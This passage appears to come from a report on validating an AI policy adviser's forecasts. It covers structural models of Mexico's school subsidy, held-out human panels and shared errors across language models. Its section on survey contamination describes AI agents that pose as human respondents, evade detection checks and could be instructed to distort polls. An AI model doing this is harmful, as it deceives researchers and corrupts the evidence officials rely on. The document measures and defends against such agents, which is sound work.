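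The predictions for girls are good. For boys, the model came within a point of actual attendance in the subsidised villages but still overstated the subsidy's effect. When Todd and Wolpin started from boys without the subsidy, the model predicted that 79 to 80 per cent would attend with it, but only 76.3 per cent of boys in the subsidised villages did. The first two rows of the table do not show this error. The measured effect for landless boys is also uncertain, because it is small and mostly not statistically significant. Attanasio and colleagues measured an effect of 6.6 points for boys of the same age in a broader sample of poor households, which would make the overestimate less serious.

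A ministry can use a model of this kind to examine proposals that no trial has covered. Suppose an adviser suggests replacing the monthly payments with a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade. In Todd and Wolpin's simulations, the bonus raised the share of children finishing ninth grade by about 10 percentage points. But it added only 0.21 years to girls' average schooling, compared with 0.54 for the actual subsidy, and cost about 40 per cent more per family. Most of the money went to children who would have reached junior secondary school anyway.

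### A peso of grant and a peso of wages

Attanasio and colleagues used the same trial to question whether wages are a good guide to the effect of a grant. They estimated a model of boys aged 10 to 16 from both the subsidised and the control villages, so they could give the grant and the child's wage separate effects. They found that the grant raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in the child's wage would.

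This is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts a subsidy from wage differences alone. It seems to contradict the equivalence too, but the equivalence treats a subsidy of 40 as a wage cut of 40 combined with an income rise of 40. An example that Attanasio and colleagues use shows why the income rise matters. A family's well-being is Y + g if the child attends school and θ(Y + w) − α if the child works, where Y is the family's other income, g is the grant, w is the child's wage and α is the unpleasantness of the work. The parameter θ is the value of an extra peso when the child works, relative to its value when the child is at school. The advantage of school is then

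(1 − θ)Y + g − θw + α.

If θ is 0.5, a grant of 40 increases this advantage by 40, but a wage cut of 40 increases it by only 20. An income rise of 40 adds the other 20, so the equivalence still holds exactly.

Whether the equivalence holds in Mexico depends on how much extra income affects schooling. Todd and Wolpin's 2003 model suggests the effect is small. In their simulations, an unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year increased schooling only about a fifth as much as the school subsidy did, at nine times the cost. If that is right, income cannot explain a large gap between the effects of the grant and the wage, and the equivalence probably fails for some other reason. One possibility Attanasio and colleagues raise is that PROGRESA paid mothers, whereas a child's wage may go to the child or to either parent.

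The two sides disagree about how to use a trial. Attanasio and colleagues argue that modellers should estimate their models from the subsidised families as well, because they can't estimate a separate effect of the grant from control families alone. Todd and Wolpin's review reports Wolpin's 2013 objection that Attanasio and colleagues had not fully specified the family's budget problem, so the data could not distinguish their model from one in which the programme has no direct effect on well-being. On this view, the control families were enough to estimate the model, and the subsidised families are more valuable for testing it.

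The finding suggests that if a ministry has no trial and bases its forecast on wages, the forecast will be too low. The simpler Mexican predictions were too low for both girls and boys, but the 2003 model's prediction for boys was too high, so applying a standard correction would be rash.

The dispute matters less for choosing between designs. Nearly all children already attended the early grades, and both teams simulated moving the money for those grades to later ones. In the 2003 model, this increased the gain in girls' schooling from 0.54 to 0.68 years at slightly lower cost. Attanasio and colleagues also found a large improvement. Their agreement is useful because the models differ so much in structure, although both teams relied on the same survey.

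### Why modellers hold data back

Leaving the subsidised families out of the estimation makes the estimates less precise. Standard statistical methods already penalise a model for having too many parameters, so modellers who wrote down one model and never changed it would do better to use all the data.

In Todd and Wolpin's experience, modellers repeatedly check how well a specification fits the data and adjust it. Todd and Wolpin suspect that this practice, which economists call *data mining*, is widespread. A good final fit may therefore show only how long the modeller kept adjusting the specification.

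Frank Schorfheide and Wolpin turned this into a formal argument for holding data back, which the review summarises. A policymaker has a trial of one subsidy level and wants to know the effects of others. Two modellers compete to answer, and the policymaker rewards them for fit. If both have the full data, each can revise the model after seeing the results and so overstate how well it fits. If the policymaker withholds some of the data and asks the modellers to forecast it, they gain less by revising their models to fit the rest. Withholding data makes the estimates less precise, so the best choice depends on how much data mining there would otherwise be. In their numerical example, the policymaker did best by withholding half the sample and giving the modellers either the control group or the treatment group, but not a mixture.

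The education ministry is in the policymaker's position, and an AI adviser that has read a trial's published results is like a modeller with the full data. The argument also shows that officials who commission a structural model should ask for a forecast of results the modellers have not seen. They could withhold the results of a local pilot until the modellers deliver the forecast.

A randomly chosen holdout tests the model only on the policy in the trial. Michael Keane and Wolpin instead tested theirs on a different policy. They modelled how American women decide about work, children and welfare, using data from states with fairly generous welfare benefits, then forecast behaviour in Texas, where benefits were much lower. This test is closer to what a ministry needs when an adviser proposes a subsidy outside the range of past experience. But Texas differs from other states in more than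 its benefits, so a bad forecast would have been harder to interpret than one in a randomized trial. The result is also less definite than the one from Mexico. Keane and Wolpin judged their forecasts plausible, and more plausible than those of a purely statistical model.

### The record beyond Mexico

Todd and Wolpin's review tabulates 24 projects that combine a structural model with a trial or a similar natural experiment. Only 12 tested the model on data they had not used to estimate it. Economists may also be more willing to publish a model that passed such a test than one that failed, so the success rate among the 12 probably overstates how often such models pass.

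Several mechanistic models have predicted behaviour well in data that was not used to estimate them. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan estimated a model from teachers in a rural Indian scheme that paid them according to the days they attended, and accurately predicted the attendance of teachers outside the scheme. Sebastian Galiani, Alvin Murphy and Juan Pantano modelled where poor families in Boston choose to live. They estimated the model without the families whose housing vouchers were valid anywhere, and it reproduced those families' moves. Joseph Kaboski and Robert Townsend used data from before a Thai village credit programme to predict its effects on consumption and investment, and their predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the actual effects.

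Sometimes a much simpler model is enough. Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias used one in which parents decide about each child separately and don't look ahead. According to the review, it gave reliable forecasts for cash transfers in both Mexico and Ecuador. A ministry's own analysts could build a model this simple.

The failures are just as relevant to a ministry. Eleanor Choi estimated six versions of a model of work and welfare from the control group of a Minnesota trial that let the treatment group keep more of their benefits when they earned money. Some versions fitted the control group very well, but all of them predicted either a small fall in working hours or a rise, whereas the trial showed a substantial fall. They did no better in Vermont, where they predicted that more people would claim welfare but the trial found no change.

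Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith modelled a Canadian earnings supplement for people who left welfare for full-time work. Their model closely matched the rate at which people found jobs in British Columbia but overestimated it in New Brunswick. To match the New Brunswick data, they had to assume that looking for work was harder there. A ministry that borrowed a model from another region could make the same mistake, and a good fit in the original region would not reveal it.

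### Policies that the equations leave out

A structural model can predict only the effects that work through channels its builder included, and most models include little beyond the household budget. In the Mexican equivalence, it makes no difference whether the mother or the father receives the money. Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio found that this can matter a great deal. They used a standard model of food spending to predict the effect of PROGRESA's payments in Mexican cities. The model predicted that families would spend a smaller share of their budget on food, as families usually do when they grow richer, but the share rose. The model's parameters were stable only among households headed by single women, which suggests that the model failed elsewhere because the payments gave wives more say over spending.

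Reluctance to claim a benefit is also hard to model in advance. Some families turn down money they are entitled to because they find applying shameful or troublesome. As Todd and Wolpin point out, data from a control group can't show how many would do so, because nobody in the group was offered the benefit. The modeller needs evidence from an existing programme, and has to assume that people would feel the same way about the new one. Most models that predict a policy's effects in advance also treat the policy as a surprise, so they can't show what families would do between its announcement and the first payment.

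Other policies are meant to change what a structural model holds fixed. In Colombia, a programme sent visitors to poor families' homes every week to help parents play with and teach their young children. The economists who modelled it allowed the visits to change the model's parameters, so they couldn't have estimated the model from the control group or predicted the effect beforehand. Information campaigns are less of a problem if the survey has asked people what they believe. Researchers in Mozambique recorded how likely women thought they were to become pregnant, and used a model to predict the effect of telling them the true risk. The model predicted that the share intending to use contraception would rise by 4.8 percentage points, and the rise in the experiment was 4.4.

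A household model also leaves out people whom the policy affects indirectly. In a Danish experiment, job-search assistance helped unemployed people find work faster, but those in the same counties who didn't receive it did worse than similar people elsewhere. The Mexican subsidy could also raise child wages as children left work. When Todd and Wolpin assumed a 25 per cent rise, the predicted gain in schooling shrank by 15 per cent for girls and 31 per cent for boys. Attanasio and colleagues measured a rise of only 6 per cent, but a permanent national programme could affect wages more than a two-year trial. Equilibrium models are designed to estimate such indirect effects, but none of the three projects in the review that modelled effects on other people or markets tested its predictions on held-out data.

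## The case for held-out human panels

A ministry with a held-out human panel can ask families whether they would be too ashamed to claim a school subsidy, whereas the builder of a household model has to guess how many would be.

The other simulators all imitate people, and each can imitate them badly, whereas a panel's answers come from real people. Those answers can also be newer than the adviser. If the ministry interviews parents in March, an adviser that finished training in January can't have learned from what they said. Officials can verify this from two dates, but they may never learn what text a language model was trained on.

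The obvious objection to human panels is that they cost more than a language model, which can imitate a panel in minutes. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), treatment effects simulated with GPT-4 had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects in 70 pre-registered experiments. That is impressive for an old model, but correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicted exactly twice every real effect would still score a perfect 1. An adviser built on a related model may also share the simulation's remaining errors.

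*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested language models that answer for particular people. The models recovered people's general profiles fairly well, but in judgment tasks they behaved more like the rational agents in economics textbooks than like real people. This is a problem when testing a subsidy, because an adviser trained on economics papers may also expect the textbook response.

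*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that matching people's answers to each question isn't enough either. Suppose half of all parents are short of money, half live far from a school, and these are the same parents. A simulated sample could match both figures while giving the two problems to different parents. The ministry would then underestimate how many families need both a bus and a subsidy.

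### Participation as a condition

Some researchers object to replacing people with simulations even when the predictions are good. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that nobody should simulate a population for policy without its participation. They want the people affected to help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. They also want those people to read the results in plain language, compare them with their own experience, and have a formal opportunity to contest them.

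The argument for held-out human panels is partly about accuracy. People know from experience when a model misrepresents how their community makes decisions, and technical reviewers may not notice. Mothers in a remote village could tell the ministry that girls leave school because the road is dangerous, a problem no subsidy would change. The argument is also political, because how much a society owes its poorest families is a question of values, and a simulation can make it look like a technical question that only the modelling team can answer.

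A panel meets this demand only partly. Parents who tick boxes on a finished questionnaire are being consulted, and Luo, Arora and Guirado consider consultation insufficient. The ministry would have to involve some parents in writing the questions. Luo, Arora and Guirado also argue that whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, so the ministry should let another body, such as the national statistics office, run the panel.

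It goes too far to treat any conflict between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the simulation. Parents, for example, can be wrong about what they will do next year, and a model based on attendance records may predict it better. The case for deferring to the community is stronger on which outcomes matter, because parents are the better authority on that.

### Running a sound panel

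Recruitment should start from a random draw, for example from a register of families with school-age children, so that every family has a known chance of selection. Volunteers are much cheaper, and *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites evidence that volunteer and representative samples often give similar treatment effects. But a random draw makes it harder for AI to enter the panel. *Public opinion trends in American society* judges the threat from AI substantially greater when respondents can sign themselves up than when researchers select them beforehand. Many people selected at random decline, however, and those who accept may be unusual.

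The ministry then randomly assigns the families to two groups. One group reads a description of the subsidy, the other reads about the current rules, and both answer the same questions about enrolment. Neither group should see the adviser's forecast, because it could influence their answers.

Before the interviews, officials register the questions, the main outcome, the method of analysis and the rules for excluding careless respondents. Otherwise an official who hopes for 8 points could try several outcomes and report the one closest to 8.

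The statistics office keeps the answers sealed until the adviser has submitted its prediction. Sealing them matters even when they are newer than the adviser's training data, because many advisers can search the web or read files that officials give them. Once the ministry publishes the results, the answers may enter the next model's training data, so each new generation of adviser needs a new wave of interviews. Held-out waves have been used before. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a study that tested simulated respondents against later waves of a Dutch probability panel.

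Old survey waves remain useful for correcting a language-model simulator. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used answers from a 2016 American election survey to estimate the error in GPT-3.5's simulated answers for 2020. Without a correction, the simulated intervals contained the true average in only 3 per cent of tasks. But answers used to correct a simulator cannot also test it independently, so the ministry needs separate respondents for correction and testing.

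### What 1,000 people per group can detect

Suppose each group has 1,000 parents. In the group that reads about the current rules, 70 per cent say they will enrol their child, and in the subsidy group 73 per cent do. The estimated effect is 3 points, and its standard error is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀) = √(0.73 × 0.27/1000 + 0.70 × 0.30/1000) = 0.020,

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares in the two groups and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4 points, so it runs from −1 to 7. It excludes the adviser's forecast of 8 points but not the possibility that the subsidy has no effect.

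The ministry was somewhat lucky to get this result. If the true difference in answers is 3 points, only about 70 per cent of panels this size would produce an interval that excludes 8. With 1,700 parents per group, about 90 per cent would. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way requires nearly 4,000 parents per group. A panel this size is too small to give useful estimates for small subgroups. With 100 single mothers per group, for example, the interval extends more than 12 points either way. Weighting the sample to make up for families who declined usually widens the interval further.

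Sampling error comes from chance in who is selected for the panel and is unrelated to the adviser's mistakes, so it makes a check weaker without making it circular.

### People compared with simulated users

The most direct comparisons between people and the language models that simulate them come from customer service. In τ-bench, a standard test, an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order, and another language model plays the customer. Two teams replaced the simulated customer with people.

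For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in nearly every group they compared. Each person tried 4 of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Across six levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with Americans by 15.1 percentage points on average. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time with Americans. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 31 per cent of the time with Americans. Part of that last gap may come from choosing the hardest tasks because all five simulated attempts had failed, since a sixth might have succeeded.

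The team also ran all 115 retail tasks with different models playing the customer. The same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator moved the result by more than the whole effect the ministry's adviser predicts. Results varied least from run to run when GPT-4o played both agent and customer, and officials could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest the variation may have been low because the agent and customer were similar.

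The simulated customers represented Black speakers of African American Vernacular English much worse than white speakers of Standard American English, with an average gap of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. This supports Luo, Arora and Guirado's concern that simulations may misrepresent marginalised groups in particular.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that an agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with 451 human participants and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, humans compared with one another scored 92.7, while the best of the 31 models used to simulate users, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so a ministry can't count on the next model to close the gap. Better instructions may not close it either, since GPT-5-mini's score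 on a subset of tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 after the researchers rewrote its prompt to correct the faults they had found.

The participants in both studies were playing customers, and returning an order is very different from deciding on a child's schooling, so we can learn little about a subsidy from the sizes of these gaps. The advice in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* applies better to policy. The paper recommends comparing many options with simulators and then testing a smaller selection with people. A ministry could simulate 20 subsidy designs and show three of them to a panel. The paper also warns that agreement among several simulators cannot replace the human test.

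### AI among the respondents

A panel loses its advantage if language models fill in the answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a person. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the agent evaded 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attempts to detect automated answers, and its operator could instruct it to distort a poll. Westwood called this a "potential existential threat to unsupervised online research".

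Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent's ability to complete a survey doesn't show that agents are completing surveys in practice. They distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and agents that operate undetected in a panel with no human involved. They say Westwood tested an agent that had been given the survey, whereas a panel company also checks identities and tracks behaviour across many studies. They also criticise him for withholding his code. One co-author works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

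Leib Litman, co-founder of the rival company CloudResearch, makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, where he considers human fraud the larger problem. His team showed pictures of everyday objects to suspicious respondents who claimed to be American, and 96 per cent used the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. A ministry surveying parents in its own country would learn little from such respondents, even though they are human.

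Several teams have since measured how common AI responses are, and their results range from under 1 per cent to over 80. The lowest figures come from a study that Prolific funded, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for paid online tasks. The study's abstract instead reports 13 samples from 10 platforms and gives 11 to 16 per cent for MTurk. The study relied mainly on Prolific's automated detector, which had caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a trial and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector and that Prolific has a financial interest in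 the result.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in 2025. It flagged anyone who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9 per cent had submitted answers they probably hadn't written themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for repeated copying and pasting and asked people whether they had used AI. In their standard survey, they flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on MTurk.

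The newest measurements are in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used five tests, including instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and counted anyone who failed at least one. Unlike the other teams, they also gave the tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 per cent of them failed.

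| Study | What counted as a sign of AI | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated software completing the survey | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Text the participant could not have typed | not tested | 9% (Prolific) |
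| Xu and Malkin | Repeated copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |

The rates differ mainly because the studies counted different things. A parent who ticks the boxes herself but asks ChatGPT to write a comment would pass a test for automated software and fail a keystroke test. Prolific's study counted this kind of help separately from agents. The threshold also affects the rate. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45 per cent of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Many of them may have had innocent reasons, which is why Xu and Malkin required repeated copying and pasting.

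The platform also matters a lot, and MTurk did worst in every study that included it. Around 41 per cent of Xu and Malkin's MTurk participants came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together. Some of those who admitted using AI may have been clicking at random. On Prolific, by contrast, 6 per cent of participants failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from the failure rate among people tested in person.

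These results mostly support Westwood's critics on how common AI agents are today, at least on the better platforms. But he is right about what such agents can do. An agent that an expert designed with full knowledge of Zhang and colleagues' tests evaded every test it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1, which would deter someone who takes surveys for money but not a lobby that wants a ministry to approve a subsidy worth millions.

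AI answers can also make the panel agree with the adviser. Suppose the subsidy changes real parents' answers by 3 points, while AI respondents react as the adviser expects, by 8. If 9 per cent of the answers in each group come from AI, the panel will show an effect of about 3.5 points, which does little harm. At 41 per cent it will show 5 points, and at 84 per cent it will show 7.2 and appear to confirm the adviser. AI answers that ignore the description would instead shrink the measured effect. The keystroke study estimates that undetected cheating at the rate it found can reduce measured effects by 10 per cent and increase the sample required by up to 30 per cent, so a panel that needed 1,000 parents per group could need up to 1,300.

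Simple precautions help keep participants from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they detected no use. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked less well, because many people gave useless answers instead. For a decision as large as a national subsidy, interviewing a random sample face to face is probably worth the expense.

### Opinions that AI has shaped

Face-to-face interviews ensure that a parent gives her own answer, but she may have formed it in conversation with a chatbot. If she has asked one about her son's schooling for months and now believes what it told her, identity checks won't detect its influence. Rilla and colleagues call such lasting influence "residual spillover". They cite evidence that people's spoken language has changed since ChatGPT's release, and that brief use of a language model can make people's later ideas less varied. 404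 Media also describes two studies of AI's power to sway voters, and Spiro has tested AI's influence on human forecasters.

Whether this undermines the check depends on what the parent does next. If the chatbot's praise for the subsidy leads her to enrol her son, her answer was correct, and the chatbot is part of how families now make decisions. But if she tells the panel she will enrol him and then keeps him at work, she has repeated the adviser's mistake, and thousands of other parents who use the same chatbot may do the same. The ministry could ask panel members how often they use chatbots and compare the subsidy's effect on heavy users and non-users. The comparison would be only suggestive, because the two groups probably also differ in age, education and income.

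### Effects that a panel misses

Each parent answers for her own family at today's wages and prices. She can't know that local farmers will offer her son higher wages once other boys leave the fields for school, as happened in Mexico, or that the classroom will have 60 children. Asking more parents doesn't help, since they all answer as if the village will stay the same.

Panels also can't observe long-term effects in time to check the current adviser. If the ministry wants to know whether the subsidy helps children now in third grade finish ninth grade, it will have to wait six years. It can interview the same families every year, but it will have replaced its adviser several times before the results arrive.

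The most serious problem is that people don't always do what they say. Suppose a subsidy would really raise enrolment from 70 to 73 per cent. If 80 per cent of parents who haven't read about the subsidy say they will enrol their child, and 83 per cent of those who have read about it say so, both figures are too high but the difference is correct. But if reading about a generous subsidy makes parents feel they ought to say yes, the second figure might be 88 per cent. The panel would then agree with the adviser's 8 points, even if neither had learned anything from the other. Such answers are therefore likely to be a noisy reference for a backtest.

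The ministry can reduce this problem by asking parents for permission to look up their children in the school register a year later. Better still, it can pay the subsidy to a random half of the panel and see who enrols, which turns the panel into a small randomized trial.

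## Whether separate training gives language models separate errors

A language model trained on separate text is much cheaper to consult than a panel of families, but it can catch an adviser's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Most research on whether models make the same mistakes compares models from different companies, and those models may have learned from much the same text.

### Models from different companies

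Kim and colleagues collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rates were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

Choosing models from different companies makes little difference to these figures. On Helm, pairs from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, and on the second leaderboard about 7 points more often. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 74 per cent of their joint errors. Goel and colleagues, using their measure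 of agreement beyond chance, CAPA, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, cite an audit of ten widely used test sets that found wrong labels on at least 3.3 per cent of items on average. If Helm's questions have a similar error rate, about a third of the errors recorded for a model that scores 90 per cent could be mistakes in the key. Two good models would both answer those questions correctly and be recorded as making the same error.

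Similarity also affects how models grade one another, which matters if the ministry has its simulator score the adviser's proposals. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

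Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation (phi) between pairs of models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent.

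In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest phi coefficient, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.46. The models also shared a bias toward seeing contradictions where most people saw none, which accounted for about half of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong.

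People's errors were less alike than the models'. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies an average phi of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favours people, because the annotators' majority answer was counted as correct even if most of them misread the sentence.

### Forecasts of real events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used a task closer to policy advice. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding the 154 events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. All three models also gave probabilities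 that were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The figure of 0.77 overstates how far the models share mistakes, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss even though neither has made a mistake.

Luck of this kind can't explain the whole correlation. The combined forecasts of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, so luck can account for at most about that much. By a rough calculation from Spiro's figures, two models share a squared error of about 0.125. At least about a third of this shared error must therefore have another source, and part of it may come from news that the users had read and the models hadn't.

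In a second study, Spiro looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. The study covered 179 questions that opened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and resolved well after it. Users' forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts over that period, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecasts also tended to point towards the true outcome, so users who were just learning more would have moved the same way.

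After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that users had moved about 2 per cent of the distance towards the models, with a confidence interval from −3 to 7 per cent. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so it is weak evidence that human panels are safe from AI influence. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, and parents on a ministry's panel may rely on chatbots more.

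The third study compared users' average errors with the models' across five topics. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, users overestimated the chance of events by 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9. Spiro concludes that the models learned biases that people already had. For questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, but the change was not statistically significant, and five topics are too few to support a firm conclusion.

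### Different makers, similar text

These studies don't settle whether training models on separate text gives them separate errors, because the companies' training text overlaps heavily. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) notes that major model families learn from similar mixtures of web text, code and curated writing. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* found that even teams that filter the web independently keep many of the same pages.

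Kim, Kohli and Spiro compared models from different makers that were trained on mostly the same text. If shared text causes shared errors, these models' errors should be highly correlated, but something else the models have in common could produce equally high correlations. A ministry can conclude that buying its simulator from a different company is not enough to avoid shared errors, but it can't conclude that training one on different text would fail.

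Researchers have studied whether different data leads to different errors in image recognition. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image models, mostly of similar accuracy. Two copies of a network with different random starting weights had the most similar errors. The errors grew less alike as the researchers changed the settings, then the architecture, then the training objective and finally the dataset. A model trained on a separately collected dataset was better than the standard network at recognising man-made things but worse at recognising natural ones. However, the pairs with the least similar errors tended to differ in both objective and dataset, so the effect of data alone is unclear.

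### Closer tests with language models

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of training text, because it compares language models that differ only in the text they were trained on. The model trained on openly licensed text did best on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge. It did significantly worse on everyday common sense than models trained on three other collections, possibly because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs or articles about hobbies.

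Training on different text therefore changed which subjects the models did poorly on. This is encouraging, since two methods fail together less often when they do poorly on different cases. But the paper reports only accuracy, and two models with different scores can still fail on many of the same questions.

Other researchers have compared *internal representations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied small models each trained on a single language. They gave pairs of models the same sentences in translation and measured how similarly the two models arranged them, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.78, and it fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer matched. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, compared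 with 0.18 after shuffling. The similarity also increased with the amount of training text.

Zhou and colleagues also took an English model's representation of a country, rotated it to fit a German model's coordinates, and inserted it while the German model was completing a sentence about another country's capital. In 85 per cent of cases, this made the German model more likely to name the capital of the country whose representation was inserted. Inserting random numbers had the same effect about half the time. The test matters because, as they acknowledge, similarity scores alone can be misleading.

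So training models on separate text is not enough to make them represent the world differently. This is less of a concern for a policy check because the models shared correct facts about capitals, which a ministry would want its adviser and simulator to have in common. The experiments didn't test whether models trained in different languages also share errors, such as overestimating how strongly parents respond to money.

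In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) found that different training text can also make models' representations differ. They trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts fell between pairs of opposites, for example whether "wedding dress" was closer to red or to white. In all 32 comparisons, learning a second language changed these positions more than a different random start did.

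By contrast, giving the two models separate English documents made no consistent difference. Training a simulator on a different kind of text may therefore do more to make it independent of the adviser than training it on different documents of the same kind. But the models were very small, and the study measured shifts in concepts' positions rather than errors about policy.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) measured errors by asking four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, yes-or-no questions about ten features of each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. The models tended to go wrong on the same features, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98, although these rest on only ten features. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions, and in about four-fifths of those cases they said a script had a feature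 it lacked.

Fukui blames the errors on the models' shared training text. Another explanation is that some questions were vague. The question of whether a script is "used for religion" accounts for 44 per cent of the unanimous errors, and many scripts have carried some religious writing, so answering yes is often defensible. Without that question, the correlation still averages 0.87. But since the models all learned from the web, Fukui's results can't show whether models trained on different text would make the same mistakes.

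The most encouraging result comes from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's work on political texts. They compared generative models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, with RoBERTa, an older language model that they fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. They measured overlap as the number of texts that both models got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. (For the ministry's adviser and simulator, which were both wrong on 21 of 100 policies and disagreed on 18, it would be 21/39, or 0.54.)

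| Task | Two generative models | Generative model and RoBERTa | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether politicians' tweets were civil | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Whether texts described a threat | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

In the first task, all five generative set-ups misclassified the same 298 tweets, and RoBERTa classified 182 of those correctly. But among the threat texts that human coders had labelled "unclear", RoBERTa correctly classified only one of the 44 that every generative model had missed.

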